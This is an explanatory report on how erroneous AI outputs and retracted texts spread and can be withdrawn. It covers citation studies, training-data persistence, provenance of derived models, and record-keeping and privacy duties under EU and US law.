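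An index by model name would not have identified the misrouted responses, because Sonnet 4 had the same name on the right and the wrong servers. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) propose tagging every response with the exact model file, the prompt template, the version of any searchable document store, the safety filters and the settings for choosing words. They write that mainstream software for running models does not do this. The tag would also have to identify the server to catch the misrouting. A customer can build part of the index by saving the time, the model name and any request number the provider returns.

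### After a journal retracts a paper

Researchers have studied scholarly retraction much more closely than any other kind of withdrawal. When a journal retracts a paper, it normally publishes a notice, and public databases record the retraction. Later authors can therefore find out about it, but many cite the paper anyway.

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew 400 papers at random from 52,975 that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex, a public index of research, had entries for 397 of them. Works published a year or more after the retraction had cited 212 of these papers (53 per cent). The one-year gap excludes many citations by authors who had finished writing before the retraction.

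The median paper in this group received one late citation, while a single paper received 637 of the 2,210. OpenAlex marked 392 of the 397 papers as retracted when Gracia checked in October 2026, so missing database entries are unlikely to be the main problem. The citing authors either did not check for a retraction or took the reference from a source that had no warning.

Few people who cite a retracted paper mention the retraction. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) reports that Hsiao and Schneider (2021) found the retraction acknowledged in only 5.4 per cent of the passages they examined in PubMed Central. *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (2025) reports that Hamilton (2019) examined 358 post-retraction citations in radiation oncology and found that 92 per cent treated the retracted paper as legitimate.

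Retraction still reduces citations, by about 60 per cent compared with papers that remain in good standing, according to an estimate by Kühberger and colleagues cited in the same review. This is compatible with Gracia's result, because a paper whose citations fall from ten a year to four still counts as cited.

*Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found that retracted papers with many media mentions gained citations after retraction, while those with none showed no significant change. Some of the extra citations may come from critics, so the rise doesn't prove that more people were misled. But if citing authors acknowledge retractions as rarely as Hsiao and Schneider found, critics can account for only a small part of post-retraction citations overall.

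Retraction also leaves earlier citations in place. A study claiming that ChatGPT greatly improves students' learning appeared in May 2025 and had hundreds of citations by the time its publisher withdrew it, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Researchers who cited it before then could not have known it would be withdrawn, but *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) still treats citations that predate a retraction as a problem, because they mislead readers if nobody updates them. A Wikipedia editor can add a warning in a minute, whereas a journal article usually stays unchanged unless someone asks for a correction.

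Indirect use of a faulty output may do more harm than direct use. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* cites work by Huang and colleagues (2025) that found papers citing a retracted paper only indirectly were harmed more than those citing it directly. Something similar could happen with report A, since a reader of email F has even less reason than a reader of A to look for a correction.

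### Do AI systems notice a correction?

A withdrawn text can also stay in the data that developers use to train models. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of research papers for training, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, roughly a third of those he searched for. Of 145 sampled papers, 115 (79 per cent) had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection.

Official corrections to laws are no more effective. Of the 2,082 errors that the EU had corrected and Gracia could test, 1,989 were still in a legal training dataset. The French text of one directive required companies to keep certain records for at least one year, but the corrected text required two.

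Gracia then asked five openly available models 59 questions about corrected passages. When a model chose one version, it chose the wrong one 45 per cent of the time. He could not show that the errors came from these datasets. In a second test, which is more useful for anyone planning a withdrawal, he showed the models the original and corrected passages side by side and asked which applied.

| What the model saw | How often it chose the corrected passage |
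|---|---|
| The two passages alone | 53% |
| The passages and the name of the law | 53% |
| The passages with dates and the labels "original" and "corrigendum" (correction) | 93% |

Without labels, the models did little better than chance, and the larger ones mostly chose whichever passage came second. With labels, the four larger models were right at least 99 per cent of the time. The labels made the task easy, and stronger models might do better without them. An AI model also did nearly all the reading and judging in the study, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops tools in this area. Still, the result makes sense, because a reader can't tell from the text of a rule whether someone has replaced it.

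The manufacturer's agents have the same difficulty when they find both versions of report A in a shared folder. One gives 97 per cent and the other 79, and the agents can't tell from the numbers alone which is right. A label such as "version 1, withdrawn" would probably be enough to show them, if it is in the text they read and not just in a register elsewhere.

### Three withdrawn proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

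OpenAI put a notice explaining the gap on each withdrawn paper, and revised 14 other papers to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify what they depended on. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised the error had spread to three papers and that he expected people to find more errors.

The withdrawal was fast and fairly complete within OpenAI's own collection. The company controlled all the files, and a mathematical paper normally states which earlier results it uses, so someone who finds a broken step can look for the papers that rely on it. OpenAI had no comparable list of papers to check outside the collection, because anyone could download the manuscripts from a public website.

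There is no public sign that anyone outside OpenAI had built on the three papers in the day before their withdrawal. But others were quick to use the rest of the release. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 of the 372 problems that same month and described a separate paper by Xie that uses a lemma (an intermediate result) from one of the surviving manuscripts. The manuscript proves a limit on what certain shallow circuits can compute, and the separate paper extends it to circuits of any fixed depth. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also lists several papers by outside mathematicians that followed an earlier result. The sign error would have been much more likely to affect other people's work if OpenAI had found it a month later.

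Withdrawing an output doesn't always invalidate work that relies on it. Xie points out that a lemma may remain valid even if the argument around it fails, so an author who used one lemma from a withdrawn paper needs to know which step failed. OpenAI's notices identify the step, which the author would have to work out if the paper were only marked "withdrawn". Similarly, a colleague who took only the supplier's address from report A can ignore the correction if the notice identifies the delivery rate as the error.

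### A dataset with no list of its descendants

Withdrawal is much harder when nobody has a list of what people made from the original, as happened with LAION-5B. Developers used this public dataset of five billion images with text to train Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in the dataset. It recommended that developers retire the models trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them where feasible.

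Cesarano and Monperrus write that nobody could automate this, because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it. Removing the images from the dataset would not change a model that had already learned from them. Developers had also built further models on the first ones, and nobody could list them all.

Several common practices make such models hard to trace. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, or average the parameters of several models into a new one, which has several parents. Compressed copies often keep the original model's name but behave slightly differently. Cesarano and Monperrus add that existing formats for signed build records assume that each product has one parent and that repeating the process gives the same result, neither of which is true of trained models.

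The two researchers propose that each developer sign a statement of what its model derives from, without revealing trade secrets. If every developer did this, someone could list the models derived from LAION-5B. But a developer that admits to using a tainted dataset may face legal claims, and one that stays silent may never be found out. The researchers therefore expect that regulation or contracts will have to require some disclosure.

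### Known recipients and open publication

When the manufacturer knows who received report A, it can at least track the withdrawal. If it sent the report to 40 organisations and 37 have confirmed the correction, it has three left to phone. It can ask each organisation how it used the delivery rate and, under the one-step rule, ask it to warn its own recipients. The manufacturer can't make them correct their documents unless a contract requires it, and some will have made decisions they can't reverse. But everyone on the list has a chance to act before the wrong figure does more damage.

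After open publication, the producer has no such list. It can mark its own copy, publish the correction and ask search engines and databases to show it, but readers have to check. The retraction studies suggest that most don't, so software should check for them. Gracia notes that Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, already provides retraction data that software can read. A word processor or an AI agent could look up each source before using it and warn if it has been withdrawn. This would catch a citation to a retracted paper, but not a number that someone copied without its source.

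A company can also prepare for corrections before it publishes. If it shares a link to the report instead of attaching the file, everyone who opens the link later will see the current version. People who have already copied the old figure into their own work will still need a warning.

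## Who must keep records, and what limits how much they may keep?

To withdraw supplier report A, the manufacturer needs a list of everyone who received it, but no general law requires a company to keep such a list for an ordinary business report. The EU requires logs for certain uses of AI, and American brokers have to keep their business messages. Privacy law limits how much any company may record, because a list of who read a report is also a record of what those people did.

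### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act includes a duty to mark AI-generated content, but its record-keeping rules mostly concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that compares valve suppliers would not normally count as high-risk, so the Act would not require a log of how it wrote report A.

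An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count. Suppose the manufacturer uses one, and it writes a paragraph advising against an applicant. A recruiter pastes the paragraph into an email, and the hiring manager rejects the applicant. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which supplies the agent, and the deployer, which uses it (here, the manufacturer).

| Article | Who | Duty |
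|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs for at least six months |
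| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days (10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure) |

The provider and the manufacturer each have to keep only the logs under their own control, according to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. If the recruitment agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider may have all the logs and the manufacturer none. The manufacturer would be wise to secure access to the logs in its contract, in case a rejected applicant complains.

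Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 73 was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems. Because the rules for classifying those systems were postponed, it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

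Some systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A recruitment tool with poor logs could therefore stay on the market for years.

### Do the logs follow an output?

The logs are meant to ensure "a level of traceability of the functioning" of the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. They must cover events that help people spot risks or major changes in the system, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. A log that ended when the recruitment agent delivered its paragraph would probably meet these requirements.

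The Act lists specific contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on video with a database. For each use, the log must show at least:

- when the use started and ended;
- which database the system searched;
- the input that led to a match;
- who verified the result.

The last item extends slightly beyond the output, since it shows who confirmed a match, but not whether the police then arrested anyone. *Record-Keeping*, appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, also focuses on the system. It recommends recording each run of the model, along with the training data and versions behind it, so that engineers can find the inputs that cause faults.

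Other articles come closer to forward tracing. Article 26 requires police to document each use of biometric identification on recorded material in the relevant police file, which connects the result to a case. Article 86 gives people harmed by certain AI-assisted decisions a right to an explanation, including the role the AI played. The manufacturer could hardly explain its decision to the rejected applicant without knowing that the agent's paragraph had reached the hiring manager. But Article 12 does not require the manufacturer to record the email, so it might have to rely on what people remember.

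Article 20 has a similar limit. If the provider discovers that one version of the agent marks down applicants who took parental leave, it must correct or withdraw that version and inform the manufacturer, but the article does not require anyone to find the applicants the manufacturer has already rejected.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs are inadequate even while people are still working with the system, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which a list of inputs and outputs doesn't reveal. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* similarly argues that a company needs more than an organisation chart to prove human oversight. It needs to record who the reviewer was, what that person had the authority to decide, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

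### What missing records could cost in court

A company can be better off in court without records than with good ones, because the injured person normally has to prove the case. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (the Product Liability Directive) reduces this advantage. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took care, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. In May, the EU corrected the date from 9 December.

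Suppose an AI scribe writes a false penicillin allergy into a patient's notes, so a surgeon chooses a less suitable antibiotic and she suffers lasting harm. If she sues the scribe's maker, she has to prove that the software was defective, that she was harmed, and that the defect caused the harm.

Once a claimant has made her claim plausible, the directive requires the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company may also have to compile new documents from its data, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. The directive also sets out what courts must presume in certain situations.

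| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
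| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The directive's preamble gives an example of the second situation, a product that lacks the legally required means of logging. Once Article 12 applies, a court could therefore presume that a high-risk AI system without proper logging is defective.

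This penalty may not apply to a company that made logs and later deleted them. A defendant has to disclose only the evidence it has, so a company that deleted its logs after the AI Act's six-month retention period could argue that it had nothing to disclose. Yet an injured person has three years to sue after learning about the harm, the defect and the company responsible, and a manufacturer can normally face claims for ten years after the product's release, so a claim could arrive years after the logs were deleted. California's law on AI-assisted police reports avoids this mismatch by requiring police to keep the first draft for as long as the report.

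Companies also have their own reasons to keep logs longer. The scribe's maker might need the logs to show that its draft was correct and the doctor added the allergy.

The disclosure rules cover only the two sides in the case. The scribe's maker may have the AI draft, but the hospital has the signed note, the later copies and the prescription. If the patient sues only the maker, national law determines whether she can get evidence from the hospital. The EU had planned an AI liability directive that would have let courts order organisations using high-risk AI to disclose evidence, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that EU lawmakers were split in October over bringing such rules back.

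The Product Liability Directive also contains a rule similar to food law's "one step back" rule. If an injured person can't identify a responsible company in the EU, she can ask the distributor that supplied the product to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable itself.

### When the directive doesn't help

The manufacturer could not use the directive to recover its losses on the contract with the late supplier. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely for professional use, and loss of non-professional data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for their financial losses.

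Report A isn't a product either, because the directive's preamble excludes information. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in 2021 under the previous directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and one reader had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

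AI software is a product that writes information, so courts will have to decide when a false sentence is evidence of a defect. The false allergy is a stronger case than the horseradish because the scribe's whole purpose is to record accurately what people said. The safety people can expect of it therefore depends on what it writes.

National governments must turn the directive into law by 9 December 2026, and many look likely to be late. In the summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany has since published its law, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), but by 4 December the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person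 generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

### Brokers have to keep the message

American brokers work under an older and broader rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, requires them to keep the messages they send and receive about their business, including internal memos and approvals, for at least three years. If an agent writes a research summary and a broker emails it first to a colleague and then to a client, the firm has to keep both emails. These record two handovers that an Article 12 log might not contain.

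Firms can store these records in a form that nobody can overwrite. Since 2023, they can instead use a system with an audit trail, which must be able to recreate the original after any change or deletion.

In its annual oversight report for 2026, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers, says its existing rules apply whether a person or an AI tool produced the content. FINRA suggests that firms consider logging prompts and outputs, and tracking which version of a model they used and when. It also warns that an agent's many steps can make its results hard to trace or explain. The report creates no new duties, so a firm may keep the emails an agent wrote but have no record of how the agent wrote them.

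Even this strict rule doesn't stop staff from using unrecorded channels. Since late 2021, the SEC has imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on firms whose staff discussed business by text or on apps such as WhatsApp without keeping the messages. Likewise, if a company logs every use of its official AI tool, some employees may switch to a private account.

### A log of readers is a log of people

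If the manufacturer recorded everyone who opened any document an agent wrote, it could use the record to send corrections. The record would also show who had read a summary of the redundancy plans, who kept returning to the page on parental leave, and who was working at midnight.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers such a log because it contains data about identifiable people. Two of the regulation's principles are especially relevant:

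- **Data minimisation.** An organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose.
- **Storage limitation.** It may not keep the data in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires.

To warn readers about the wrong delivery rate, the manufacturer needs to know who received report A, but not how many minutes each of them spent on page 3. A vague purpose, such as "in case we need it one day", would not justify keeping either record.

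The AI Act does not override these principles, as the European Union restated when it amended the Act in July. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* calls the Act's six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for deciding how long to keep data. But the minimum applies only to the logs of high-risk systems, so it doesn't justify keeping six months of reading records for ordinary reports.

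An access log can contain data about both the reader and the person the document describes. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a customer of a Finnish bank wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches. He could learn the employees' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights and the bank had taken account of the employees' own rights. A patient who asks a hospital who opened her false allergy record could get a similar answer.

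Employers must be especially careful because staff can't easily refuse monitoring. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer who lost his job after his employer read private messages he had sent from a work account. The court said that national courts judging workplace monitoring should ask, among other things, whether the employer gave notice, how far the monitoring went, why it was necessary, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A company that logs how its documents move would have a good answer to the last question if it had first tried recording only handovers.

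A company may also start using a trace for a new purpose. If the manufacturer began using AI to judge employees' performance from the log, the AI Act would probably class that AI system as high-risk. The manufacturer would then have to tell the workers and keep the AI system's logs as well.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A company that keeps a log can't fully control who will later read it. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days after users deleted them, and the publishers feared that it was losing evidence. On 13 May 2025, New York judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete.

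The order affected most ChatGPT users, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the case. It did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI kept no logs of their conversations. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost in June. Its duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

The dispute then turned to who could read the logs. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. A more senior judge, Sidney Stein, upheld Wang's order in January 2026.

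The publishers had a fair argument, because they could not study conversations that OpenAI had deleted. The users did too, because many had deleted chats they wanted gone, and removing a name doesn't always disguise someone who has described their illness, job and town. The logs are also only a partial trace, since they record what ChatGPT wrote but not what its users did with the text.

### Ways to record less

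An organisation can reduce these risks by designing its records to hold less. Each method makes some later question harder to answer.

To record that a report went to the contractor, the manufacturer could log the file's hash instead of its text. But an edited copy won't match the hash, and if everyone deletes the file, nobody can recover the text from the hash.

Hashing people's names protects them much less, because anyone who has the staff list can hash every name on it and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation stops outsiders from doing this, but whoever has the key still can.

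Logs that can only be added to, like those in the SCITT standard, create a further problem when the law requires a company to erase someone's data. One solution is to encrypt each person's details with a separate key and destroy that key when the data must be erased. This leaves the log intact, but investigators can no longer read those details either.

A company can have one person hold the log and another hold the names of the people in it. The log could show only that "reader 4471" opened report A, while the company's data protection officer keeps the list that links numbers to names. If someone finds that the report gives the wrong delivery rate, the officer can send the correction to every reader without telling the investigator who they are. Finding out who relied on the report takes longer, because the investigator has to justify each request for a name. The method also works poorly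 in small teams, because if only one person writes board papers, everyone can guess who reader 4471 is. The GDPR still applies to the company's log, because the company can reconnect the numbers with the names.

Under short retention with legal holds, a company deletes records on a fixed schedule but suspends deletion of relevant records if a dispute begins. This protects people in the great majority of cases, where nothing goes wrong. It fails when a fault takes a long time to appear. For example, if the company deletes its logs after six months and a supplier's deliveries only start running late in the eighth month, a legal hold can't recover the logs.

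Different records can have different time limits. After a month, the manufacturer might delete the list of who opened report A, but keep the handover record naming the contractor for as long as the report is in use. The handover record contains much less about individuals and is more useful for a withdrawal.

A company could keep detailed records when an output affects someone's job, health, money or legal rights, and only a short entry otherwise. The expense and intrusion of detailed records are easiest to justify for these uses, but someone has to know in advance which uses will matter. The search that gave West Midlands Police a nonexistent football match was a routine question about a past fixture, so the force would probably have kept only a short entry for it.

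Software could instead copy the agent's log and the handover records into long-term storage when an output's role changes, such as when an employee attaches report A to a board paper or a contract. This would preserve the records of many outputs that become important later, provided that the employee uses a system that records this action and the company has not already deleted the log.
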